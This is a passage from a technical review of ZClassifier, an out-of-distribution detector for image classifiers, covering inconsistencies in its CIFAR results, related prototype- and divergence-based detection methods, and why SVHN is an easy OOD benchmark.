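|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.44 | 83.3% | 79.3% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| 1.11 | 75.1% | 66.3% | 53.2% | 54.0% |
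| 2.00 | 49.7% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 35.5% |

The network without the KL term lost accuracy under this noise about as fast as the softmax classifier, which very large logits would have prevented. If we assume for simplicity that the correct logit leads nine equal logits by the same margin in every image, the accuracies at a noise level of 1.11 imply a margin of about 2 without the KL term and about 3 for the ResNet version with it. A mean of 2 for one class and 0 for the rest scores 0.50 against the nearest prototype, the same as an output with no evidence for any class, so means of that size couldn't have separated the two groups.

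That makes the penalty on means that overshoot a less likely cause than it looked from the formula alone. It is still possible, because adding the same amount to all ten logits changes the score without changing the predicted class, and the noise test would not show such a shift.

The variances seem a more likely explanation. If Shim's code computed the cross-entropy from sampled logits, training would tend to shrink the variances, and without the KL term nothing would pull them back towards 1. A log-variance of −2 for all ten classes adds 5.7 to the score, and −6 adds 25. Familiar images could then get very high scores, while OOD images with weaker features could have log-variances nearer 0 and lower scores.

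The reversal could also happen if the code followed the printed loss, which uses only the means. Without the KL term, nothing would then train the log-variances. Their random initial weights would still turn larger features into log-variances further from 0, and the score rises whether a log-variance moves above or below 0.

### The CIFAR-100 results

With CIFAR-100 as ID, the August version reports an AUROC of 1.0000 for ResNet on both kinds of noise. On SVHN, ResNet has an AUROC of 0.9682, an AUPR of 0.8921 and an FPR@95 of 0.1063. The other two networks have these results, with the OOD datasets labelled as in the August version:

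| OOD label | VGG AUROC | VGG AUPR | VGG FPR@95 | No-KL AUROC | No-KL AUPR | No-KL FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1538 | 1.0000 |
| SVHN | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.3069 | 1.0000 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.3069 | 1.0000 |
| Uniform noise | 0.9897 | 0.9835 | 0.0331 | 0.0000 | 0.3069 | 1.0000 |

The no-KL rankings are now completely reversed, so their AUPRs depend only on the group sizes. CIFAR-100, like CIFAR-10, has 10,000 test images. An AUPR of 0.1538 therefore corresponds to an OOD set of 26,032 images, the size of the SVHN test set, and 0.3069 corresponds to one of 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table labels them the other way round, which suggests that someone swapped "CIFAR-10" and "SVHN" in these rows.

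The same correction doesn't fit the ResNet result labelled SVHN. For two groups of equal size, an AUROC of 0.9682 and an FPR@95 of 0.1063 imply an AUPR above about 0.895, even if the misranked OOD images rank as high as possible. The reported 0.8921 is slightly too low for CIFAR-10 but well within the possible range for SVHN. The mix-up may therefore affect only some of the rows, and VGG's nearly perfect values don't help determine which.

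Whichever label is right, VGG separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. This is hard to believe because both datasets consist of small photographs of animals and everyday objects, and some classes are very similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as ID, MSP and the energy score reached an AUROC of only about 0.88 on near-OOD images.

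The network without the KL term also separated the two datasets perfectly, although in the wrong direction. Perfect separation by two differently trained networks raises the serious possibility that the program prepared the two sets of images differently. For example, it might have rescaled the pixel values of the ID images but not those of the OOD images. Weaker contrast could then lead to weaker signals, whatever the pictures showed. Shim's experiments provide no direct evidence of such a mistake, but it would be easy to make and to test for.

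### Do skip connections explain the gap between ResNet and VGG?

Shim attributes ResNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 to its skip connections, which are supposed to keep the latent distributions informative under the KL penalty. The CIFAR-100 results don't follow this pattern. VGG has a higher AUROC than ResNet on the dataset labelled SVHN (0.9997 to 0.9682), and ResNet is only slightly ahead on uniform noise (1.0000 to 0.9897).

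The comparison can't isolate the effect of skip connections, because ResNet-18 and VGG-11 also differ in depth and layer arrangement. Distance-based scores can vary a lot between networks for other reasons. Müller and Hein compared two image classifiers, SwinV2-B and ViT-B16, on photographs of objects outside the training classes. Both use skip connections, and their classification accuracies were similar (87.1% and 84.5%), but with the Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% of the OOD images as in-distribution and ViT-B16 accepted 31.3%.

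Shim takes part of the theoretical support from a study of generative models, where extra connections fed the latent variables into several layers of the network that produces the image. In ZClassifier the latent variables are the final output, so there are no later layers to feed. ResNet's skip connections are all in the earlier layers that compute features. They may still help, but if so, they work through a different mechanism.

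The direct test is to train ResNet-18 several times with its skip connections and several times without them, changing nothing else. Shim's tables don't include this comparison.

### Do the reported statistics fit together?

To support the argument about architecture, Shim compares the covariance matrices of the ResNet and VGG logits, which record how much each logit varies from image to image and which logits vary together. The Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 55.63 for the two ZClassifiers and 0.17 for two softmax classifiers.

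A difference of 55.63 between the covariance matrices is far too large for networks that reached their training target. If a network placed every CIFAR-10 test image exactly on the correct prototype, its covariance matrix would have a norm of 0.3. Two matrices with that norm can differ by at most 0.6. For a difference of 55.63, at least one matrix must have a norm of at least about 28. Reaching that norm by scaling up the prototypes would require logits almost ten times as large.

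The noise test, however, implied margins of only about 3 for ResNet. Both results could be true if an image's ten logits tend to rise and fall together, since a common shift adds to the covariance but not to the margin, though the outputs would still be far from the prototypes. Perhaps Shim computed the covariance from some other quantity, such as a sum over several latent dimensions.

Shim interprets Bartlett's test inconsistently. The test checks whether groups have equal variances, and a small p-value is evidence that the variances differ. For ZClassifier, Shim takes p-values below 0.05 as confirmation that the classes have distinct variances. For the softmax classifiers, the p-values are close to zero in every dimension, yet Shim takes this as a sign of equal variances. The softmax logits in fact show differences in variance between classes at least as clearly as ZClassifier's do.

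The classification results in the August version are also inconsistent. Every class in the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images, so the accuracy must equal the average recall, where recall is the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. The July figures are consistent with this. For ResNet, the ten recalls average 0.839 and the accuracy is 0.84. The August version reports an accuracy of 0.84 but an average recall of 0.71, so at least one of those figures is wrong or comes from a different run.

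Errors like these make it risky to rely on any single number in the paper without the code that produced it, and Shim's July version doesn't link to any code. The nearly perfect AUROCs may still be correct, but nobody appears to have independently replicated the results.

### Missing comparisons and settings

The OOD tables don't compare ZClassifier with any other detector, which is strange because Shim had already trained softmax classifiers and could have computed MSP and the energy score from their logits. In tests by Liu and colleagues on the same two datasets, both scores had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.92. The ResNet version of ZClassifier would easily beat both, and the VGG version would lose to both. But Liu and colleagues used a different network and training, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

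Each result also seems to come from a single training run. The results could vary a great deal between runs, especially if the score depends on variances that the loss doesn't train the network to use. The choice of test images matters little, because each group has at least 10,000. ResNet-18 reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in these experiments but usually reaches about 95% when fully trained, so longer training might also change the detection results. Shim doesn't report the learning rate or the number of passes through the training data.

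The noise settings are missing too. "Gaussian noise" could have almost any mean and spread, and the pixel values may or may not have been clipped to the normal range. An image with pixel values far outside that range is a much easier test than one within it.

Shim gives conflicting descriptions of the score, so its target is uncertain. The August version includes the CIFAR-100 results but still describes the evaluation as limited to CIFAR-10.

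### What would a replication have to fix?

Anyone replicating the experiments should write down the exact score, including its target and sign, before looking at OOD images. The sign needs particular care because pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors, requires higher scores for outliers and sometimes adjusts published formulas to match. If the score uses prototypes, the program should select the prototype using the predicted class, not the test image's label.

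A simple control would test for differences in image preparation. The experimenter would load some ID test images through the code meant for OOD images and compare their scores with those of the other ID test images. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is close to 0 or 1, the detector is responding to how the images were prepared.

The report of the results would need at least:

- the training settings, and the spread of results over several runs
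- the distribution, clipping and rescaling of the noise
- the number of images in each group, and which group counts as positive
- the mean and variance parts of the score, for ID and OOD images separately
- MSP and energy results from an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and training

Running more rivals would take little extra work, since pytorch-ood includes a ready-made CIFAR-10 benchmark that runs many detectors on one pretrained network.

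The most informative addition would be a series of networks trained with different weights on the KL term. Shim tested detection at weights of 0 and 10, and the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.01 to 0.9994. If the AUROC changes smoothly between them, it passes through 0.5 at some weight, where the score separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs no better than chance. That weight might differ for each kind of OOD image. A replication could show whether 10 is safely above all of these crossing points or happened to suit the three OOD sets that Shim tried.

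## How have related methods used a reference distribution, and how well did they work?

ZClassifier uses one Gaussian per class over the logits as its reference, fixed before training. Other detectors learn the reference during training or compute it afterwards from the trained network's outputs. Some use a single reference for all classes, some use several per class, and many define it over the features or the softmax probabilities. Their published tests compare them with other detectors, which Shim did not do for ZClassifier.

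### The bottleneck rate

A variational information bottleneck puts a narrow, noisy channel inside a classifier. The main network turns each image into a Gaussian over a short list of numbers, called the code. A small second network receives a random sample from that Gaussian and predicts the class from it. The training loss is

loss = cross-entropy + β × rate

rate = KL(image's Gaussian ‖ reference distribution)

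The rate penalises codes that carry more detail than the classification needs, and it can also serve as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) used a code of three numbers and a mixture of 200 Gaussians as the reference. They trained the mixture together with the rest of the network and did not tie any of the Gaussians to a class. Training moves the mixture to where the training images' codes lie, so a high rate means that an image's code is unusual.

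They trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The OOD images were uniform noise, handwritten digits (MNIST), and the clothing pictures flipped vertically or horizontally. The comparison score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR@95:

| OOD images | Plain network, entropy | Plain network, entropy at temperature 100 | Bottleneck, rate |
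|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.873, 79.5% | 0.992, 0.6% | 0.976, 9.6% |
| MNIST digits | 0.732, 78.4% | 0.889, 41.9% | 0.927, 27.3% |
| Vertical flip | 0.856, 64.5% | 0.921, 38.5% | 0.897, 34.4% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.660, 86.7% | 0.678, 77.1% | 0.687, 73.0% |

The rate beat the plain network's entropy on all four tests. But dividing the plain network's logits by 100 before the softmax (a temperature of 100) removed much of that lead, and the plain network then did better than the rate on noise.

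Raising the temperature to 100 probably helps because the score then ranks images by how widely their logits spread. At that temperature the ten probabilities are almost equal, and their entropy is approximately ln 10 − V/20,000, where V is the variance of the ten logits. The plain network's logits already contained a good signal for detecting noise, but ordinary entropy loses most of the information about their spread once one class dominates.

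The high temperature made entropy much worse at finding misclassified clothing, lowering its AUROC from 0.913 to 0.747. The rate was also weaker than entropy at that task (0.847 versus 0.912 in the bottleneck network), because it measures something other than the network's confidence in a class. Some images had a low rate although the network split its prediction between two classes, and a handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate although the network classified it confidently. A learned mixture can put a Gaussian wherever many training images land, even between two classes, so it can separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones better than ZClassifier's score can.

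The rates for horizontal flips are low mostly because of the test itself, since a mirrored shirt still looks like a shirt. Only sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which all point the same way in the dataset, had clearly higher rates.

Later results show that the rate depends heavily on β. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, trained bottlenecks on FashionMNIST that differed only in how strongly the loss weighted the rate. With a weight of about 1/56 relative to the cross-entropy, the rate separated uniform noise from clothing perfectly. With a weight of 1/2, the AUROC was 0.571, close to guessing. (Some of Fischer's figures for digits and flipped images can't be right. An FPR@95 of 12.3% implies an AUROC of at least 0.83, but the table pairs it with 0.667.)

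In training, Fischer's own method replaces the mixture with one learned Gaussian per class and penalises the divergence of each image's code from the Gaussian of its correct class. This penalty is ZClassifier's KL term, but with a learned prototype mean and covariance. At test time, however, Fischer computed the rate against a separately trained mixture and did not use the class Gaussians to detect out-of-distribution inputs. That rate also detected uniform noise perfectly.

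### Average softmax outputs as templates

KL Matching needs no special training. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2022, described the procedure:

1. Run held-out in-distribution (ID) images through a trained classifier and group them by predicted class.
2. Average the softmax outputs in each group. The average is the template for that class.
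3. For a new image, compute the KL divergence from its softmax output to every template and take the smallest as the score.

The held-out images don't need labels, because the grouping uses the network's own predictions.

ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a familiar image can get a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) just because the exact breed or model it shows is hard to determine. The method addresses this problem with templates that record which confusions are normal.

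Suppose the template for "husky" is 0.60 husky, 0.35 malamute and 0.05 teapot. An image with predicted probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, in the same order, has a divergence of 0.006 from the template. An image with 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 has a divergence of 0.69. Both have an MSP of 0.55, but only the second has a high probability for a class that the network doesn't usually confuse with husky.

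KL Matching would rank inputs the same way as MSP if each template were a fixed one-hot vector and the order of the divergence were reversed. The divergence for class *k* would then be −ln p_k, which is smallest for the predicted class. In this sense MSP already compares each output with fixed class prototypes, and KL Matching replaces them with measured ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both scores on a ResNet-50, along with MaxLogit, which simply uses the largest logit. These are the AUROCs on real photographs:

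| Trained on | OOD images | MSP | MaxLogit | KL Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Textures | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Scenes from 69 other classes | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

KL Matching beat MSP in four of the five tests and tied in the other. Its AUROC was about the same as MaxLogit's, but its AUPR was clearly higher on the ImageNet tests (0.46 versus 0.32 on Places365 scenes, for example). This means fewer of its highest scores were false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommended MaxLogit, which needs no held-out data.

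The templates also require memory and computation that grow with the square of the number of classes, *K*. There are *K* templates of *K* numbers each, and every new image must be compared with all of them. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider this manageable for 1,000 classes, where the templates hold a million numbers, but prohibitive for tens of thousands. With 20,000 classes, the templates hold 400 million numbers.

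### One Gaussian per class in the features

The best-known method of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2018. As Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, summarise it, the method models the training features with one Gaussian per class and measures how far a new image is from them. In the common version all classes share a covariance matrix Σ, and the score for an image with features *h* is

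score = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class *c*.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. The mean part of ZClassifier's score is therefore the special case in which Σ is the identity matrix and the class centres are one-hot vectors. In that case, a deviation of a given size from the prototype counts the same in every direction, whereas estimating Σ from data makes even a small deviation count heavily in directions where the training images hardly vary.

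But the method requires inverting the matrix, and Hendrycks and colleagues got numerical errors whenever they tried it with 1,000 classes. Müller and Hein have since used the method on ImageNet classifiers, and their results varied widely between networks.

Results on smaller datasets are uneven too. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) lists figures from the first OpenOOD benchmark, published in 2022. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.888 on far-OOD images and 0.665 on near-OOD images. A score based on the distance to the nearest training images, which assumes no particular shape for a class, reached 0.928 on far-OOD and 0.905 on near-OOD images. When six CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other four were OOD, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell to 0.429,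 meaning that images from the unknown classes tended to get slightly smaller distances than images from the known ones.

Dinari and Freifeld gave two reasons why such scores fail. The features of a class are often far from Gaussian, and many OOD images fall well inside the Gaussians of the known classes, a problem no threshold can fix. They therefore trained a new latent space in which the classes form nearly round Gaussians, far from each other and from the origin. One loss term pulls images towards their class, and others push the classes apart. At test time, they also weighted the class likelihoods by how well the model could reconstruct the features. They reported state-of-the-art results in 2022 without using any OOD data in training.

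ZClassifier's prototypes are close together relative to their width. Each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are √2 ≈ 1.41 from each other and 1 from the origin. About 24% of random samples from the truck prototype lie closer to the automobile centre than to the truck centre. This doesn't imply poor classification, because a trained network can still output means close to the right centres. But it does leave little space between prototypes where an OOD image could stand out.

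Another approach trains the class Gaussians as part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a latent Gaussian and then reconstructs the image from it. Orglmeister and colleagues describe conditional Gaussian distribution learning (Sun and colleagues, 2020) as a VAE with one Gaussian per class. The method computes the probability that an image belongs to each class's Gaussian and uses a fixed threshold on that probability to decide whether to reject the image.

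### A codebook of distributions

The Distance Aware Bottleneck combines the bottleneck with the idea of class centres. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced the single mixture with a codebook, a short list of learned Gaussians that together summarise the training set. The score is a weighted average of divergences:

score = sum over codes j of w_j × KL(image's Gaussian ‖ code j)

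The weight w_j is proportional to the frequency of code *j* in the training data times exp(−α × the code's divergence from the image), so the nearest codes dominate the average. Training cycles through updating the network, reassigning images to codes, moving the codes, and recounting how common each code is.

With a single code, the method is the older bottleneck with one Gaussian as its reference. With as many codes as training images, it would simply store them all. Apostolopoulou and colleagues used ten codes for CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over ten runs:

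| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| Older bottleneck, mixture of ten Gaussians | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Distance Aware Bottleneck | 0.986 | 0.922 |

The new method beat an ensemble with five times as many parameters. Its classification accuracy was 95.9%, close to the plain network's 96.2%. Shim reported a higher AUROC on SVHN, but that result apparently came from a single run of a less accurate classifier.

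The older bottleneck's poor result is surprising after the FashionMNIST experiments. Both bottlenecks in the table used ten Gaussians and an eight-dimensional code, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap. One difference is that the divergence from a mixture must be estimated from random samples because it has no closed formula, while the divergence from each separate code can be computed exactly. The weight on the rate might also matter, given what Fischer found. The AUROC on SVHN was also unstable, with a reported uncertainty of ±0.081.

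The codes had no labels, but during training each ended up closest to images of mainly one class. Some cats in the test set were closest to the code that mostly represented dogs, and the network was likely to misclassify these images. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore produced something close to one Gaussian per class, although the choice of ten codes made that outcome easy.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues also attached the method to an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 codes. On ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 OOD images, it had an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.642 for an ensemble. Training only the added layers gave an AUROC of 0.732, so a pretrained classifier can get most of the benefit without being retrained.

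### Learned prototypes with a decoder

Orglmeister and colleagues' prototype VAE has almost the same KL term as ZClassifier. The term penalises the divergence of an image's Gaussian from a unit-variance Gaussian centred on a prototype of the correct class. But the prototypes are learned, and they lie in a separate latent space, which has 128 dimensions for CIFAR images. The network classifies an image by its distances to the prototypes and also has to reconstruct it.

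The method flags an image as OOD if either a distance score or the reconstruction error is high, and does not use the KL divergence for this decision. The reconstruction error is meant to catch OOD images that land near a prototype, since the decoder has learned to reconstruct only familiar things. Orglmeister and colleagues also chose not to use the plain distance to the nearest prototype, because they expected OOD images to land between the classes. In a plot of the latent space for CIFAR-10, most CIFAR-100 images landed there.

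These are the AUROCs, with the nearest-neighbour score for comparison:

| ID dataset | Prototype VAE, near / far | Nearest neighbours, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.965 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 / 0.906 | 0.905 / 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.653 / 0.742 | 0.799 / 0.822 |
| ImageNet | 0.696 / 0.801 | 0.808 / 0.980 |

The method was best on handwritten digits and fell behind as the images became more varied. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 48.8%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier used for the nearest-neighbour score. It did better on a narrow practical task, distinguishing people and trains from false detections in video from a commuter train, with an AUROC of 0.888.

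Reconstruction seems to account for much of the detection performance on far-OOD images. A version with the same latent size that used only distances reached 0.763 on both kinds of OOD image for CIFAR-10. ZClassifier has no decoder, so it may miss OOD images that distances alone don't detect.

### Is one prototype per class enough?

A class such as "lion" may include close-ups, distant groups and cubs. Pulling all of these images towards one prototype could leave the class spread out, with room for OOD images among its members. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong et al., 2024) therefore introduced PALM, which gave each class six learned prototypes.

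PALM scales every image's features to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and models class *c* as a mixture of bumps on that sphere:

density at z ∝ sum over prototypes j of w_j × exp(κ × p_j · z)

Here p_j is a prototype, κ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the weights w_j link each training image mainly to its nearest prototypes. One part of the loss pulls images towards their own prototypes, and another keeps the prototypes of a class together and those of different classes apart.

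Lu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five OOD datasets, including SVHN. They compared PALM with CIDER, a similar method with one prototype per class:

| Training | Score at test time | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, one prototype | Nearest neighbours | 0.893 | 40.9% |
| PALM, six prototypes | Nearest neighbours | 0.921 | 30.2% |
| PALM, six prototypes | Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 28.0% |

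In the main comparison, the first and last rows differ by 4.5 points of AUROC. The difference is about 2.8 points when both methods use the same score. PALM differs from CIDER in more than the number of prototypes, but Lu and colleagues also varied that number within PALM and found that one prototype per class was worse than several.

PALM's best version uses its prototypes only in training. At test time it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which has one centre per class. So the six prototypes helped to train better features, and a single Gaussian per class then worked well on those features. The same distance had done poorly with ordinary features on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 benchmark (0.514 near, 0.701 far), though that benchmark used different OOD datasets.

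Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, retrained PALM and found that 55 of its 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, as with leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train. Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class in advance, rather than using the same number for all. It clusters the class's images using features from a separate pretrained network and picks the number that balances fit against complexity. After this change, no prototypes from different classes nearly coincided.

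It is less clear whether this improves detection. Peng and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.929 for APEX and 0.925 for their retrained PALM. But their five separate results for APEX average 0.939, and PALM's originally published average was 0.938. When they gave the chosen numbers to the wrong classes, the average FPR@95 rose by only 0.7 points, less than the reported uncertainty of 1.3 points.

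The evidence for using several prototypes per class is mixed. They helped PALM on CIFAR-100, but Orglmeister and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried them in their VAE. Neither result transfers directly to ZClassifier, because both methods place prototypes in a space where a class can vary in many ways. ZClassifier has only one logit per class, so its logit space has no separate regions for two kinds of lion. The earlier layers have to remove the differences between them, and may also remove details that would have identified an OOD image.

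### Fixed targets for OOD images too

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, are also trained towards fixed distributions. They output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities and has one positive number α_k per class. Dividing α_k by the total of these numbers gives the average probability of class *k*, and a larger total means more certainty about the probabilities. With ten classes, an output of ten 1s gives a flat distribution, in which every possible set of probabilities is equally likely. An output of 91 for "truck" and 1 for each of the other classes has a total of 100 and strongly favours "truck".

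A prior network learns to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred on the correct class for ID images, and a flat one for OOD images. ZClassifier has no such training target for OOD images. Training a prior network therefore requires OOD images, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the method's performance depends on how well those images represent the ones it is later given.

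Evidential deep learning is a related method that needs no OOD images in training. According to *probly* (2026), a standard version sets α_k to 1 plus *e* raised to the logit, and measures unfamiliarity as the number of classes divided by the sum of the α_k. This "vacuity" is 1 for the flat output and 0.1 for the sharp truck output above. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) explains that a KL term pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards a flat Dirichlet. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) defines the family by its ability to fall back on a uniform prior for unknown inputs. But without OOD images in training, the loss does not directly train the network to fall back.

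The order of the KL divergence affects whether an ambiguous ID image looks familiar or OOD. Suppose a group of similar ID images is 70% trucks and 30% automobiles, and each has a sharp Dirichlet target whose parameters total 100. If the loss is KL(output ‖ target), the best output is the average of the targets, with 64 for "truck", 28 for "automobile" and 1 for each of the other classes. The total is still 100, which indicates a familiar but ambiguous image. If the loss is KL(target ‖ output), the best total is only about 3.5, lower than the 10 of the flat Dirichlet, so an ambiguous ID image would appear less familiar than an OOD one. Malinin and Gales switched to KL(output ‖ target) in 2019, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that this improved the uncertainty estimates.

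ZClassifier uses the order KL(output ‖ prototype), which keeps the best variance at 1 for the same 70/30 group. The opposite order would raise the variances for "truck" and "automobile" to 1.21, so they would reflect ambiguity but still not unfamiliarity.

The main criticism of this family, made in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), is that the uncertainty it learns reflects the chosen target. In the example above, if the target total is 100, a network that fits its targets outputs 100 whether it trained on a thousand trucks or a million. Uncertainty from a lack of data should shrink as data accumulates, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that many common losses for these networks fail to ensure this.

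The same objection applies to ZClassifier's variance of 1, a number that Shim chose. Detection can still work, because it only needs OOD images to get different outputs from ID images, but the size of the score has no meaning of its own.

### Does fixing the target help?

To answer this, someone would have to train the same network twice, once with fixed prototypes and once with learned ones, and use the same KL score for both. None of the methods above provides that comparison, because they differ in several ways at once:

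| Method | Reference | How it is set | Where it sits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZClassifier | One Gaussian per class | Fixed | Logits | KL |
| Bottleneck rate | Mixture for all classes | Learned | Code | KL |
| KL Matching | One average per class | Measured after training | Probabilities | KL |
| Mahalanobis distance | One Gaussian per class | Measured after training | Features | Squared distance |
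| Distance Aware Bottleneck | Codebook for all classes | Learned | Code | Average KL |
| Prototype VAE | One Gaussian per class | Centre learned, variance fixed | Code | Distance and reconstruction |
| PALM | Six prototypes per class | Learned | Features on a sphere | Mahalanobis distance |
| Prior network | One Dirichlet per class, one for OOD | Fixed | Distribution over probabilities | Uncertainty of the output |

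A good reason to fix the target is that learned references can drift together, as PALM's prototypes did. In the extreme case, a network could make a KL term zero by giving every image the same code and every class the same Gaussian, and only the cross-entropy would prevent this. One-hot prototypes are fixed, so they can't merge however heavily the loss weights the KL term. This may be why ZClassifier kept its accuracy with a KL weight of 10.

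The argument against one-hot prototypes is that they are all equally far apart, so a truck has to be as far from an automobile as from a frog, however alike the two vehicles look. Comparing KL Matching with MSP comes closest to testing this, because MSP amounts to a comparison with one-hot templates on the same trained network. KL Matching's measured templates did as well or better in all five tests on photographs. However, the order of the two distributions in the divergence changed along with the templates, and neither score affected how the network was trained.

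Two methods come close to a version of ZClassifier with learned class prototypes. Fischer's class Gaussians have learned means and covariances, and the prototype VAE is trained with a KL term of the same form. Both methods use a divergence from a learned class prototype for training but a different score to detect OOD images.

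## What does success on SVHN show?

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a set of colour photographs of digits from house numbers in Google Street View. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and has a label from 0 to 9. The official release has 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 simpler extra images that researchers seldom use.

SVHN is convenient to pair with CIFAR-10 because the images are the same size, so they need no resizing, and the two datasets have no classes in common. Other datasets need more work. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs, and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

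Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's training and test images come from different distributions. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through the features of a pretrained network. The distance was 3.3 between two random parts of the training set but 16.7 between the training and test sets. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The SVHN test images appear to be simpler on average. This difference hardly affects digit classifiers, but it could affect any out-of-distribution (OOD) score that responds to simplicity, so researchers should state which part of SVHN they used.

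### Telling the datasets apart without recognising anything

A typical SVHN image shows a few strokes on a plain background, with large smooth areas and few colours. CIFAR-10 photographs tend to have more texture and stronger contrast. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but that SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. Their channel variances add up to 156 for SVHN and 189 for CIFAR-10.

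File size is a simple measure of smoothness. The PNG format predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the errors, so smooth images make small files. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested PNG size as an OOD score for CIFAR-10. If smaller files are scored as more likely to be OOD, the results correspond to an AUROC of 0.923 on SVHN and 0.517 on CIFAR-100.

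A rule based on file size, with no neural network, labels or training, does well on SVHN and is close to guessing on CIFAR-100. It would also rank noise images completely the wrong way, because random pixels make larger files than photographs do.

### The likelihood reversal

A generative model can learn a probability density over images. It seems natural to flag images with low density as OOD, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that this fails badly on SVHN. They trained Glow, a model that converts images into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10. The table gives its results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

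| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 3.464 |
| SVHN test set | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The log density of an SVHN image was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of a CIFAR-10 test image, or about 1.1 bits for each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Two other kinds of generative model also gave SVHN images the higher density. The gap was there throughout training, and averaging five models didn't remove it. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than SVHN images.

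To explain the result, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density by a quadratic curve around the average image, which they assumed to be the same for both datasets. In simplified form, this gives

log density of SVHN − log density of CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of SVHN − variance of CIFAR-10)

where the log densities are averages over each dataset. The curvature is negative around a peak, and SVHN has the smaller variance, so the result is positive. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The formula also implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its density, and this happened for both datasets. They carried out the full calculation only for a restricted version of Glow, but the unrestricted version showed the same reversal.

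A simple Gaussian shows how an unfamiliar image can have a higher density than the training data. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 independent values from a standard normal distribution. Nearly all such images lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. Halving every value in such an image raises its density by a factor of about e¹¹⁵², yet the distribution would almost never produce the halved image.

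### Image complexity

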